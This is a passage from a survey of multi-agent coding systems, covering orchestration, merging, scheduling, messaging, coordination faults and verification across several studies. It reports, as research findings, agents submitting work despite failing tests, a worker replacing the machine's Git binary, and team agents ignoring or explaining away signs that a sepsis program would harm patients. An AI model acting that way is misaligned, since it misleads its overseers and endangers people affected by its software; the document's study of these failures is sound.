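Cho and colleagues studied two bug-fixing systems, BOAD and HyperAgent, which start each call to a worker with an empty conversation. The workers often reread code that an earlier call had covered, then quoted or paraphrased it again in their answers. In HyperAgent, turns on which the test-running worker repeated its own earlier reading produced up to 27% of all the text written while reading files. This repetition uses a lot of energy because writing a token took 30 to 1,000 times as much energy as reading one.

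Their remedy is the Librarian, a search worker that keeps one conversation for the whole task. Its memory could become outdated when another agent edits the code, so each new question comes with a list of the files and lines changed since the last one. The Librarian only searches. It returns the locations of the relevant lines, and the harness fetches those lines for the orchestrator.

With the Librarian, the two systems used 11% to 30% less energy and solved about as many tasks. Most of the saving probably came from the shorter answers. In HyperAgent with Qwen3.6-27B, letting the Librarian quote code in full raised energy use by 62 kilojoules per task, while clearing its memory between calls raised it by 20. Keeping the conversation between calls for the worker that runs tests also cut energy per task, from 147 to 127 kilojoules. But a single agent used less energy than either system did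 with the Librarian.

Cho and colleagues also tried deleting all but the last five tool results from each agent's conversation. This increased energy use in all four combinations of system and model, and reduced the share of tasks solved by 1.6 to 9.2 percentage points. In three of the four, the agents also wrote more because they had to search again for the deleted information.

Keeping a worker's conversation makes most sense when its earlier findings are likely to be useful again, as in searching code or running tests. It makes much less sense for a reviewer, whose history would include its approval of the previous version. A persistent worker can also accumulate clutter. The Librarian limits this by removing from its history any call that found no new code, but Cho and colleagues tested it on bug fixes, so its conversation never had to last through a day of building a program.

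## The orchestrator: scheduling workers and merging their code

After dividing a program and briefing its workers, an orchestrator has to decide when to start each worker, whether to wait for it, and how to combine code that several agents wrote at the same time. Human teams combine their code with Git. Each developer edits a separate copy of the project, saves changes as commits and merges them into a shared main version, and Git reports a conflict when two people have changed the same lines. Several agent systems also use Git, but code that merges without a conflict may still not work.

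### CAID from start to finish

Geng and Neubig found that extra turns did little for a single agent on Commit0 and PaperBench. In March 2026 they published CAID (Centralized Asynchronous Isolated Delegation), a multi-agent system for the same two benchmarks. Its orchestrator is an agent that plans, assigns and merges work and is instructed not to write the implementation itself.

The orchestrator begins by working out which parts of the program depend on which. On Commit0, it reads the import statements and checks which files each test uses. PaperBench has no code to read, so the orchestrator infers an order from the research paper. The result is a graph with a set *V* of units of work, usually files, and a set *E* of arrows, where an arrow (*u*, *v*) means that *v* needs *u*. If *C*ₜ is the set of units that the orchestrator has merged by round *t*, it may assign a unit only when everything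 that unit needs is already in the main version:

*v* is ready ⇔ *u* ∈ *C*ₜ for every arrow (*u*, *v*) in *E*

Suppose a small database library has a storage file, a query file, a table file that needs both, and a main file that needs the table file. At the start, only the storage and query files are ready, so two workers can begin. The table file becomes ready once both are merged into the main version, and the main file becomes ready once the table file is merged. A third worker would never have anything to do.

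With the graph in place, CAID runs a loop:

1. The orchestrator makes the project runnable, adds empty placeholders for any missing functions and commits the result, so that all workers start from the same base.
2. It splits the work into at most as many groups as there are workers. Files that depend on each other in a circle go to the same worker.
3. It assigns ready units, starting with those that let tests run sooner or that many other units need.
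4. Each worker gets a Git worktree on its own branch and edits files only there. Some shared files are off limits to all workers.
5. The worker writes its code, runs the tests that import or mention the files it changed, fixes any failures and commits.
6. The orchestrator merges the commit into the main version.
7. If Git reports a conflict, the worker that made the commit pulls the latest main version into its worktree, resolves the conflict there and commits again.
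8. The orchestrator updates the graph and gives the worker another ready unit, or leaves it idle.

The loop ends when every unit is in the main version or the agents reach their limits, which were 50 turns for the orchestrator, 80 for each worker, and two rounds of implementation.

Assignments are in JSON, a structured text format that a program can check. One for the library above might look like this:

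```
{"engineer_id": "2",
 "task_id": "query-core",
 "file_path": "query.py",
 "functions_to_implement": ["matches", "combine"],
 "complexity": "medium",
 "instruction": "Storage returns each record as a dictionary. ..."}
```

The instruction describes what the functions should do and any unfinished code they rely on, but it contains no code or pseudo-code. The worker replies with a commit, so the orchestrator doesn't have to rely on the worker's description of its changes. If a worker stops without committing, the orchestrator looks through the worker's worktree and merges whatever is complete.

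### What CAID gained

Geng and Neubig used two workers on PaperBench and four on Commit0, and compared them with a single agent limited to 100 turns. They don't state a unit for costs, but it is presumably US dollars.

| Benchmark and model | Score, one agent | Score, CAID | Minutes, one agent | Minutes, CAID | Cost, one agent | Cost, CAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 63.3 | 30 | 35 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
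| PaperBench, GLM 4.7 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 20 | 24 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| PaperBench, MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 42 | 51 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Commit0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 59.1 | 12 | 26 | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| Commit0, GLM 4.7 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 15 | 23 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| Commit0, MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 | 57.0 | 13 | 32 | 1.6 | 4.5 |

In the abstract, Geng and Neubig report improvements of 25.6 points on PaperBench and 14.7 on Commit0. These are the largest of the six gains, both from MiniMax 2.5, and the other four range from 3.6 to 7.4 points. Most of MiniMax's PaperBench gain came from the 13 of 20 papers on which it scored zero when working alone. The statistical evidence for the smaller gains is modest. Five of the six gains were significant in Geng and Neubig's one-sided tests, which check only for an improvement, but only three would be significant in ordinary two-sided tests.

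CAID was also slower in all six comparisons, even though its workers ran in parallel. CAID merges commits one at a time, and the team does more work in total. With Sonnet 4.5, the team averaged 313 turns on Commit0, compared with 85 for the single agent.

Geng and Neubig advise against trying a single agent first and using multiple agents only if it fails, because the costs add up. But their estimate includes the cost of both runs on every task. Sonnet 4.5 alone passed every test on three of the 16 Commit0 libraries. On those three, a real fallback would have skipped the multi-agent run and cost about a third or less of what CAID did. The advice holds better where a failed attempt is hard to detect, as on PaperBench.

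CAID's workers test their own code, and on Commit0 they use the same tests that determine the score, so this check is about as accurate as possible. In an early experiment on eight of the benchmark's libraries, having the orchestrator review every worker's code before merging raised the pass rate from 55.1% to 60.2% but lengthened the runs from 37 to 61 minutes.

### A separate copy for each worker

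To test whether worktrees matter, Geng and Neubig also put all the workers in one folder. The orchestrator gave them different files and told them not to interfere with one another. This arrangement scored 56.1 on Commit0, halfway between the single agent (53.1) and CAID with worktrees (59.1). On PaperBench it scored 55.5, below the single agent's 57.2 and well below CAID's 63.3. The Commit0 differences are small for a test on 16 libraries, but the pattern is plausible because a Commit0 project comes with its files laid out, so the orchestrator can easily keep the workers apart, while on PaperBench the workers create the files as they go.

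Worktrees don't make up for a bad division of the work. On simpy, a simulation library, four workers with separate files reached 92.1%, while eight workers reached only 44.3% after the orchestrator gave several of them different functions in the same file, *events.py*. Adding workers beyond four lowered the average on Commit0, and going beyond two on PaperBench raised the cost with little gain. The choice of units also matters more than how many workers are busy. In two runs on minitorch, a small machine-learning library, the team passed 34.3% of the tests when the orchestrator assigned the file that computes gradients and 8.7% when it never assigned that file.

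Workers with separate worktrees can still interfere with each other outside the project's files. In a Claude Code run that Li and colleagues examined, two workers stored their test data in the same temporary folder, */tmp/t1*. One deleted and recreated the folder, and the other kept testing with the wrong data. In another run, a worker replaced the machine's copy of Git, and every later command that used Git ran the altered version. Giving each worker its own container, a sealed-off environment with its own system files, would prevent both problems.

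### Changes that merge and changes that work together

Git compares text, so it can't detect whether two changes agree about what the program should do. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how often separately written changes work together without an orchestrator in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. Their benchmark, published in November, has 155 tasks, each with two requests for the same project that could come from developers unaware of each other. The final code has to satisfy both requests.

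In 85 of the tasks, the requests call for different changes to the same piece of code. One developer might want a list sorted with case ignored, and another might want it in descending order. Each agent replaces the same line, and either version alone fails the other request, although one line could satisfy both. In the other 70 tasks, the two changes have to share an interface, such as the one between a lookup function and the code that calls it.

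The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests on 85 of the 155 tasks. When agents worked at the same time, the researchers tried three ways of combining their changes, including having a model resolve conflicts, and counted a success if any of them worked. The last column gives token use on the conflicting tasks, relative to one agent doing everything.

| Arrangement | Conflicting requests | Shared interface | Relative cost |
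|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| One agent with both requests, delegating each to a worker | 58% | 77% | 1.58 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Two agents at once, told that the other exists | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Two agents at once, able to exchange messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
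| Two agents at once, with messages and each other's request | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |

An orchestrator that knew both requests lost little by delegating them, but two agents that each knew only one request usually failed when the requests conflicted. Knowing both requests therefore seems to matter more than doing the work in one conversation. Across six combinations of open-weight models and harnesses, the average success rate on conflicting requests fell similarly when agents worked separately, from 60% to 19%, though orchestrators reached only 46%.

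Even when each agent could run the scoring tests for its own request, the pair satisfied both requests only 38% of the time, compared with 98% for a single agent with all the tests. The self-test in CAID's loop can miss the same kind of failure wherever no test covers two workers' code together.

Merging detects only some of these failures. In 58% of the failures on conflicting requests, both changes worked alone but not together, and Git reported a conflict in nearly all of these. In 53% of the failures on the shared-interface tasks, the code merged cleanly, but the two sides used different names, function inputs or data formats. For example, one might return a list where the other expected a dictionary. An orchestrator can catch such a mismatch only by running both parts together after the merge.

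Taking turns recovers most of the loss, as the third row shows, but gives up the time saved by working in parallel. The second agent can also overwrite the first one's code, which happened in 23% of handoffs on conflicting requests. Showing the second agent the history of earlier edits made overwriting more common, because agents often took the other agent's changes for mistaken attempts at their own request.

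### From equal agents to planners and workers

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, first tried to run large teams of agents without an orchestrator. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes a system in which all agents had equal status. They coordinated through a shared file, where each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock stopped two agents from claiming the same task.

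The locks soon became a bottleneck. Agents held them too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. Some failed while holding a lock, and others edited the file without one. Cursor then dropped the locks and let agents read the file freely, rejecting an update only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the work went on for long periods without progress.

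Cursor's next system separated the roles. Planners explore the code continuously and create tasks, and can start further planners for particular areas. Workers each take one task, finish it and push the result to a shared branch without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh. Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts, but removed it because it slowed the system down and the workers could already resolve conflicts. In CAID, workers also resolve conflicts themselves.

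To test the system, Cursor had it build a web browser from scratch, mostly with GPT-5.2. Hundreds of agents ran for nearly a week and wrote more than a million lines of code in about a thousand files. Lin reports few conflicts and says that new agents could still understand the code and make progress.

Outsiders were sceptical at first because the project's automated checks were failing and it had no build instructions. After Cursor added the instructions, Willison (2026) built the browser and opened two websites, as described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a blog post named after Lin's. Both sites were readable and looked mostly right, with visible faults such as a misplaced icon on Google's home page. Willison was impressed, and took the faults as evidence that the agents hadn't simply wrapped an existing browser engine. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*,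 a news article by Goldman (2026), describes the browser as buggy and incomplete, and quotes a Cursor engineer who would not yet delete Chrome for it.

The experiment showed that a team of agents could keep adding to a large program for days without making it unusable. Cursor reported no comparison with one agent or a smaller team, so the experiment didn't show that the team was better. Cursor also didn't report what share of the standard web tests the browser passed, or what it cost. Lin puts the tokens used across Cursor's experiments in the trillions, and one trillion tokens would cost $100,000 even at 10 cents per million. A browser is also an unusually well-specified target. The project's files included the official web standards, and Willison points out that existing test suites make such a project much easier.

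### Waiting for workers or carrying on

An orchestrator can wait while its workers run, or keep working. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* compared the two on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. In the blocking version, the command that starts a worker returns only when that worker has finished, but workers started in the same turn run in parallel. In the asynchronous version, the command returns at once. When a worker finishes, the harness adds its report to the output of the next tool the orchestrator uses. The orchestrator can also pause until the next report arrives.

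The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Sol teams. For comparison, a single Sol agent scored 0.521 without instructions to work in stages and 0.577 with them.

| Instructions to the orchestrator | Score, waiting | Minutes | Cost per task | Score, carrying on | Minutes | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the delegation tools work | 0.618 | 6.5 | $1.28 | 0.559 | 2.6 | $0.91 |
| Delegate planning only | 0.634 | 4.7 | $1.12 | 0.636 | 5.1 | $1.24 |
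| Delegate all three stages | 0.631 | 9.5 | $2.29 | 0.632 | 7.6 | $2.55 |

With minimal instructions, letting the orchestrator carry on while its workers ran was much faster but lowered Sol's score by about six points. In the runs the researchers inspected, the orchestrator often acted on partial results or ended the task before its workers had finished. Telling it to collect every report removed the gap but also most of the time savings. Teams of the smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, scored the same either way with minimal instructions and took 55% to 64% as long when the orchestrator carried on.

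Waiting for a whole batch is risky when there is a deadline, because each worker's small chance of delay compounds. If each of 20 workers has a 95% chance of finishing on time, and their delays are unrelated, there is only a 36% chance that all 20 will. An orchestrator that accepts reports as they arrive is missing one worker's part on average, and can finish that part itself.

Kimi Code's run on seqtk, which passed 92 of 440 tests, is an extreme case. The workers for the *listhet* and *split* subcommands reported at 22.3 and 26.7 minutes, but the harness made the main agent wait for all 20 workers, so the agent couldn't use either report. The agent made no further tool calls before the 40-minute deadline.

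Even if the main agent had accepted reports as they arrived, the program would still have been incomplete, because 13 of the workers had written no source files for their commands when time ran out. The main agent had 22.5 minutes left when it started the workers. It could also have limited each worker to part of that time and asked for a simple working version of every command before any refinement, which would probably have left it time to fill the gaps.

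The three products that Li and colleagues studied differ in when they delegate. Codex started its first worker 4% of the way through a typical run, compared with 22% for Claude Code and 26% for Kimi Code. Codex starts workers one at a time, so it can delegate before it has planned everything, whereas the other two first prepare a script or a batch. Despite starting early, Codex created workers that never overlapped in time in 24% of its runs.

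Allowing more workers doesn't solve a scheduling problem either. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* raised the limit from five workers to twenty in ten asynchronous setups. Scores rose or fell by at most 1.6 points, while the cost per task rose by 5% to 17% in seven of the ten. The orchestrators mostly started new workers instead of giving more work to existing ones, so total assignments hardly changed.

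### What messages between agents add

In the same study, every agent had a tool for messaging any other running agent. When Sol teams delegated all three stages, 84% of their messages went from workers to the orchestrator and only 4% from one worker to another. Telling workers to treat one another as collaborators raised messages between workers from 0.7 to 1.0 per task.

Messaging didn't raise any team's score by more than chance could explain. Sol teams gained 0.4 points, with a margin of error of 1.2. Luna teams lost 7.1 points, and about half of the Luna workers' messages never arrived, typically because the worker used the wrong field name or addressed an agent that didn't exist. Most messages were progress reports to an orchestrator that would soon get the worker's final report. The most common question from Sol's workers was where to find the reference program after a worker's build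 had overwritten it, which better file handling would have prevented.

If every agent talks to every other, the number of pairs grows with the square of the team's size, from 28 for eight agents to 190 for twenty. If one agent is the orchestrator and the others talk only to it, there are only 7 and 19 connections. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, measured how agents communicate when they can choose, using 1,902 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on small programming tasks. The number of messages grew almost with the square of the team's size, but much of this growth came from an early round of introductions, and the growth levelled off in the largest teams as agents began to address everyone at once.

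Files can replace some of this traffic, because an agent writes a file once and many others can read it. On a task where each agent held part of the specification, teams of eight wrote about 42% less text when they were required to coordinate through shared files. The same rule added work on a task made of consecutive steps, where each agent needed to agree mainly with its neighbors.

More discussion doesn't guarantee a decision. Destefanis and Aste split an eight-step invoice calculation among eight agents, one step each, and all ten runs failed over whether to round at every step or only at the end. For example, 1.10 increased by 5% twice comes to 1.22 if rounded at each step and 1.21 if rounded only at the end. The agents discussed rounding in every run but never settled it, because the convention lay between two agents' steps and neither was responsible for it.

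Agents that reach an agreement may still fail to carry it out. Mediratta and colleagues report that the benchmark *CooperBench* (Khatua and colleagues, January 2026), in which agents know they are working as a team, had already shown agents breaking commitments after communicating effectively. In their own experiments, agents often tried to keep their commitments and failed. Some read messages too late or not at all. Others agreed on a correct design, but each left the merging to the other. The best version of messaging, with separate inboxes and explicit checkpoints, reached 32% on conflicting requests, while a single agent reached 62% at less than half the cost.

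### Where coordination breaks down

Li and colleagues reviewed all 1,062 runs in which Codex, Claude Code or Kimi Code could start workers, and compared each with a run of the same product working alone. Two of three annotators independently labelled each run, with good agreement (Cohen's kappa was 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The annotators found 804 coordination faults in 650 of the runs.

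| Kind of fault | Faults | Share | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared files and environment | 267 | 33.2% | An agent overwrites files meant for the final submission (120) |
| Execution governance, or managing workers once they have started | 233 | 29.0% | Workers stop before they have finished (128) |
| Dividing the task | 229 | 28.5% | Starting workers uses up the time needed for the main work (154) |
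| Context passed between agents | 75 | 9.3% | A new attempt repeats earlier work without its results (25) |

Not all of these faults made a run fail. In one Codex run, a worker replaced the main agent's finished file with a different design. The main agent had to reconcile the two, but the program still passed its test. The shares therefore show how often coordination went wrong, not how many tasks failed because of it.

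They also depend on the time limits. Workers that stopped before finishing and delegation that used up the time make up 35% of all faults, and both would probably be rarer in runs without a tight deadline. On tailspin, a tool that highlights log files, Kimi Code started 17 workers to investigate how the original behaved and waited for all of them before writing any code. Time ran out while the main agent was still planning, and the result passed none of the 785 tests. On the same task, Claude Code also delegated for too long, sending out investigators and critics until the deadline and leaving a program that didn't build.

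Each product's most frequent faults follow from its design. In Codex, workers edit the same files as the main agent while it keeps working, and 62.9% of Codex's faults were conflicting writes. Claude Code created an average of 134 workers on each hard *LoopsBench* task, and 39.8% of its faults came from starting too many workers or giving individual workers too much work. Separate worktrees would address much of Codex's problem, but Claude Code would need a limit on delegation that accounts for the remaining time.

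Faults in the context that agents pass on were the least common, although warnings about isolated agents tend to focus on them. The labels partly explain this, since leaving work unassigned counts as a fault in dividing the task. In one Kimi Code run, the main agent divided the parsers, utilities, documentation, example environments and a mock client among five workers, but didn't assign the core module to anyone. One worker reported that the missing classes prevented a full test, but the main agent never assigned them, and the submission passed no tests.

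### Diffusion of responsibility

A program can also be faulty as a whole even though each part looks acceptable to the agent that wrote it. People in groups often leave a problem for someone else to deal with, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of agents do the same.

In one experiment, agents built a program that reads hospital records and decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445, so the agents had to decide which goal to give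 up, knowing that a missed case was fatal.

In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it into eight modules and gave one to each of eight workers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The more capable models had larger gaps on this task, though on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all.

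Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the run records and mark whether any agent had tested the complete program, and what it did if it found that patients would be harmed. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole system. When they did see a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Developers usually want a worker to keep to its assigned module, but this becomes dangerous when no agent's assignment covers the whole program.

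Most remedies were unreliable. A group chat partly helped the two most capable models. Reviewers didn't close the gap, even when told to consider the safety of the whole system, and neither did telling every worker that it was personally responsible. Naming one worker as safety lead, with the authority to change any file, worked well for three of the five models. The only remedy that worked for all five combined a safety lead with a document, written by the manager before it divided the work, that set out what the complete system had to do. This combination also remained effective in the worst tenth of runs.

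In these results, the single agent's choice counts as correct. A team that misses more cases also spends less, so it partly traded one stated goal for the other. All five models come from Anthropic. But the remedy isn't specific to medicine, and a similar arrangement would probably help with other properties that no single module determines, such as startup speed or consistent rounding.

Giving one agent a leadership title isn't enough to make a team more reliable. Destefanis and Aste named one agent the coordinator but mentioned this only in that agent's prompt. The other agents didn't send their messages through it, and the teams succeeded no more reliably than teams of equals. The safety lead, by contrast, had a specific result to check and permission to fix whatever prevented it.

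## Checking the work: tests, reference programs and separate reviewers

A pipeline can repair only the faults its checks detect. The gate formula uses a single detection rate for each verifier, but in practice the rate depends on the kind of fault. For example, a compiler always catches a misspelled function name but never a date that is off by one day.

| Verifier | Faults it can detect | Faults it misses |
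|---|---|---|
| Compiler and type checker | Code that doesn't build, calls with the wrong arguments | Code that builds and does the wrong thing |
| Tests supplied with the task | Wrong results on the cases their writer chose | Everything outside those cases |
| Tests the agent writes | Slips in carrying out what the agent intended | Misunderstandings that are in both the code and the tests |
| Reference program | Any difference from the original, on any input the agent tries | Inputs that nobody tries |
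| Agent that uses the running application | Missing, broken or awkward features, even with no expected output to compare | Features it never reaches, faults it excuses |
| Agent that reads the change | Insecure code, unhandled cases, a mistaken instruction | Many faults that appear only when the program runs |

The check in each row catches kinds of fault that the checks above it miss. But the two agents at the bottom rely on a model's judgment, so they can detect a fault and still approve the work.

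The quickest checks are worth running after every merge. In one team run on solar, the Solidity compiler task, Lyu and colleagues found that a worker had called another worker's module with an argument the module didn't accept. The mistake made 34 hidden tests fail, and 80 minutes passed before a third worker fixed it. A type checker detects that kind of mismatch in seconds. In a run on delta, an agent merged a worker's commit and left Git's conflict markers in the program's only source file, and the final versions didn't build.

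Even a few supplied tests can help agents much more than a compiler does. Lyu and colleagues showed agents 93 of the 461 hidden tests for sqlparse, a Python library that parses database queries, and scored the results on the other 368. A single agent passed 86.7% of those 368, up from 71.5% when it saw no tests. Two team runs passed 86.1% and 87.0%, up from an average of 82.0% without tests. On this task, showing a single agent some of the tests raised the score more than replacing it with a team did.

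Agents sometimes submit work even though their own tests are failing. Cuadron and Gupta examined 300 submitted requests that had failed the hidden tests. In at least 43, the agent's own test output had included a test that later failed in grading, and the last result it showed for that test was a failure. A harness could block these submissions with a fixed rule, as long as the rule ignored tests that were already failing when the agent started.

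### Telling an agent to check first

An agent with a reference program can run any number of checks against it, but may stop too early. Lyu and colleagues read 17 runs in which a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent worked on hard ProgramBench tasks, and every run ended right after a passing check. On skeema, a database tool, the agent's checks never reached a working database, so they compared only the two programs' connection errors. On gittype, a typing-practice tool, the agent captured normal output and error messages together, so its checks missed that the original sends errors to a separate stream and its own program did not. This difference alone accounted for 56 to 75 of the hidden tests that a single agent failed and both team runs passed.

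To test whether more checking would help, the researchers added a short instruction, the probe sentence, to the single agent's prompt. It told the agent to run every command, option and input format of the reference program before writing code, record the exact outputs and exit codes, and check each of them before finishing. They compared this agent with the plain single agent and with a main agent that could delegate to up to 20 workers. The table shows averages over 16 hard tasks. A comparison is a command that runs both programs on the same input.

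| Model | Score, one agent | Gain from a team | Gain from the probe sentence | Extra cost, team | Extra cost, probe sentence | Comparisons: one agent, team, probe sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 | +6.7 | +275% | +50% | 15, 17, 24 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 | +0.8 | +291% | +5% | 7, 26, 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 | −1.5 | +176% | −9% | 19, 56, 10 |

The clearest case was atlas, which manages database schemas. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the hidden tests for about $2.20, the same agent with the probe sentence passed 75% for $3.80, and a team passed 77% for $31. The team's workers also mainly did checking. In ten team runs on atlas and four other hard tasks, the main agents started 151 workers, none of which wrote any of the final program.

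The average gain of 6.7 points overstates how dependable the probe sentence was. Five of the 15 scored tasks (atlas, gittype, skeema, rumdl and broot) gained between 12 and 28 points each. Gains and losses on the other ten roughly cancelled out. The median gain was 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for the team.

The sentence didn't help with every model or harness. With GPT-6 Sol, the number of comparisons and the score hardly changed. GPT-6.1 Sol ran fewer comparisons with the sentence, perhaps because it already checked its work for longer than the sentence asked, and it passed 88% on atlas either way. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't benefit in dsh, an open-source harness from DeepSeek. Its average score on four tasks there was 61% without the sentence and 57% with it, from one run each, although the sentence had raised the score on each of those tasks by at least 12 points in Codex.

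On NL2Repo, which has no reference program, the researchers told the agent to check every example in the specification instead. The average score on four hard tasks fell from 61% to 34%. One of the eight runs scored zero because the agent left two copies of the package in its workspace and the package couldn't be installed. The other runs may have scored lower because the agent concentrated on the listed examples and neglected behavior they didn't cover, but the researchers didn't test this.

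It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from probing rather than from working longer. The sentence lengthened GPT-5.6 Sol's runs by 55%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.5% on atlas with the sentence, hardly more than the 91.1% it scored when the harness simply kept it working for four hours.

### Inputs that nobody tries

A reference program shows an agent the correct output only for the inputs the agent runs. For example, delta can display merge conflicts, and the hidden tests cover 20 variations, such as an empty section, a missing end marker or markers in the wrong order. In a 20-hour run, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent first checked this feature against the reference program after about 90 minutes and then mostly reused the example files supplied with the task, which contain one ordinary conflict. It passed 5 of the 20 tests, while a team on the same task passed 18.

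Early comparison with the original program was also associated with better results. Lyu and colleagues divided delta's tests into 85 features. Within an hour, the team of agents had compared 74 of them with the original, while the single agent had compared 31. The single agent eventually passed 83% of the tests for features it compared in the first hour, 67% for those it first compared after four hours, and 33% for the few it never compared. Agents probably start with the easier features, which would explain part of the difference.

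Reusing old inputs is a particular problem after an edit to code that many features share, and the agents' own tests missed 14 of the teams' 15 coupling breaks. In 12 team runs, Lyu and colleagues found 30 points where at least five passing tests began failing and kept failing. An agent compared the program with the original after 29 of them. In 11 cases, the agent reran a large saved set of inputs and found no difference while hidden tests were failing. These 11 cases accounted for 54% of the lost tests.

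When the researchers gave four new sessions the solar code that rejected every import line, each session wrote its own programs of several lines and hit the error within 4 to 38 minutes. A pipeline should therefore generate new inputs and rerun the old ones after each merge or change to shared code.

The reference program also needs protection. A ProgramBench agent's first build replaces the original program unless the agent has saved a copy. In 4 of 11 runs that restarted from existing code, the new session overwrote its only reference, and the researchers had to repeat those runs. A harness can prevent this by keeping a copy that agents can run but not change.

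### A C compiler checked against GCC

The largest published example of building against a reference is a C compiler, which Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes in a February 2026 engineering post, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked for two weeks without internet access or an orchestrator. Each agent had its own container and copy of the code. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small file naming it, and Git made any other agent that tried to claim the same task choose another.

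Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests, because an agent that optimizes for a faulty verifier solves the wrong problem. The test suite printed only a few lines and wrote the details to log files, since long output fills up the conversation. A fast mode ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could recognize when it had broken something, but the samples differed between agents and together covered all the tests. Near the end, new features began breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks that blocked any commit that did this.

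While many separate tests were failing, the work was easy to divide because each agent could take a different one. Compiling the Linux kernel was harder to divide because the build succeeds or fails as a whole. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference:

1. The test program picked a random part of the kernel's files for the new compiler and compiled the rest with GCC.
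2. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly.
3. If the kernel failed, the test program gave some of those files back to GCC and tried again, narrowing down the file at fault.

Agents that gave the new compiler different selections of files found different bugs, so they could work in parallel again. If one file in 1,000 is at fault, halving the set of possible files with each build finds it in about ten builds. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together. If each build gave it a random tenth of the files, only about one build in a hundred would include both, so the agents needed a separate search for such pairs.

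The finished compiler has 100,000 lines, builds a working Linux kernel for three families of processors and passes 99% of most standard compiler test suites. The project used almost 2,000 agent sessions and cost just under $20,000. The compiler still relied on GCC for one early stage of booting Linux on x86 processors, and its own assembler and linker were unreliable. Its output ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. The comparison with the reference program checked whether the kernel worked, not its speed, so it could not have caught the slow output.

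Few projects have a reference of this quality. Yan points out that the best-known demonstrations of large agent teams, including this compiler, have a simple test of success that most real software lacks. For a new product, somebody has to decide what counts as correct before anything can check the work.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

A month after the compiler, Anthropic published a harness for applications that have no existing program to copy. Its author, whom InfoQ names as the engineering lead Prithvi Rajasekaran, began with web page design. A generator agent made a page, and an evaluator agent opened it in a browser and scored it for design quality, originality, craft and functionality. The evaluator's prompt included examples with detailed scores to bring its scoring closer to Rajasekaran's taste.

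The agents repeated this 5 to 15 times for each page, and a full run could take four hours. The evaluator's scores generally rose, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one. The generator also had the criteria in its prompt, so their wording influenced the designs. For example, the phrase "museum quality" made the pages look more alike.

For whole applications, Rajasekaran added a planner, so the harness worked like this:

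1. The planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification.
2. The generator chose the next feature, a unit of work the post calls a sprint, and proposed what it would build and how to verify it.
3. The evaluator reviewed the proposal. The two agents exchanged files until they agreed on a contract that defined "done" for that sprint.
4. The generator wrote the code, assessed it and handed it over.
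5. The evaluator clicked through the running application with Playwright, a tool that controls a browser, and also tested the server and the database.
6. It graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade was below a fixed threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a detailed list of faults.

Each criterion had its own threshold, so an attractive page couldn't compensate for a broken feature. The contract gave the evaluator something definite to test, because the planner's specification was deliberately general.

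Rajasekaran made the lenient evaluator stricter over several rounds by reading its logs, finding decisions that a careful person would have made differently, and changing the prompt to address them. The evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in features that took many clicks to reach. Anthropic's post nevertheless describes it as far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

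The main test was the retro video game editor, built with Claude Opus 4.5. According to figures reproduced in *anthropic agent harness design*, a set of notes on the post, a single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full harness took six hours and cost $200. The planner turned the one-sentence request into 16 features over ten sprints. The single agent's game didn't respond to the player. In the harness's version, Rajasekaran could move a character and play, although the character sometimes overlapped a platform and one level had a wall too high to jump.

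*Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, another summary of the post, lists some of the bugs the evaluator found. A tool for filling a rectangle placed tiles only at the two corners because nothing called the code that filled the area. A request to reorder animation frames failed because the server read the word "reorder" in the web address as a frame number. Both faults are easy to miss when skimming the code but obvious when using the feature.

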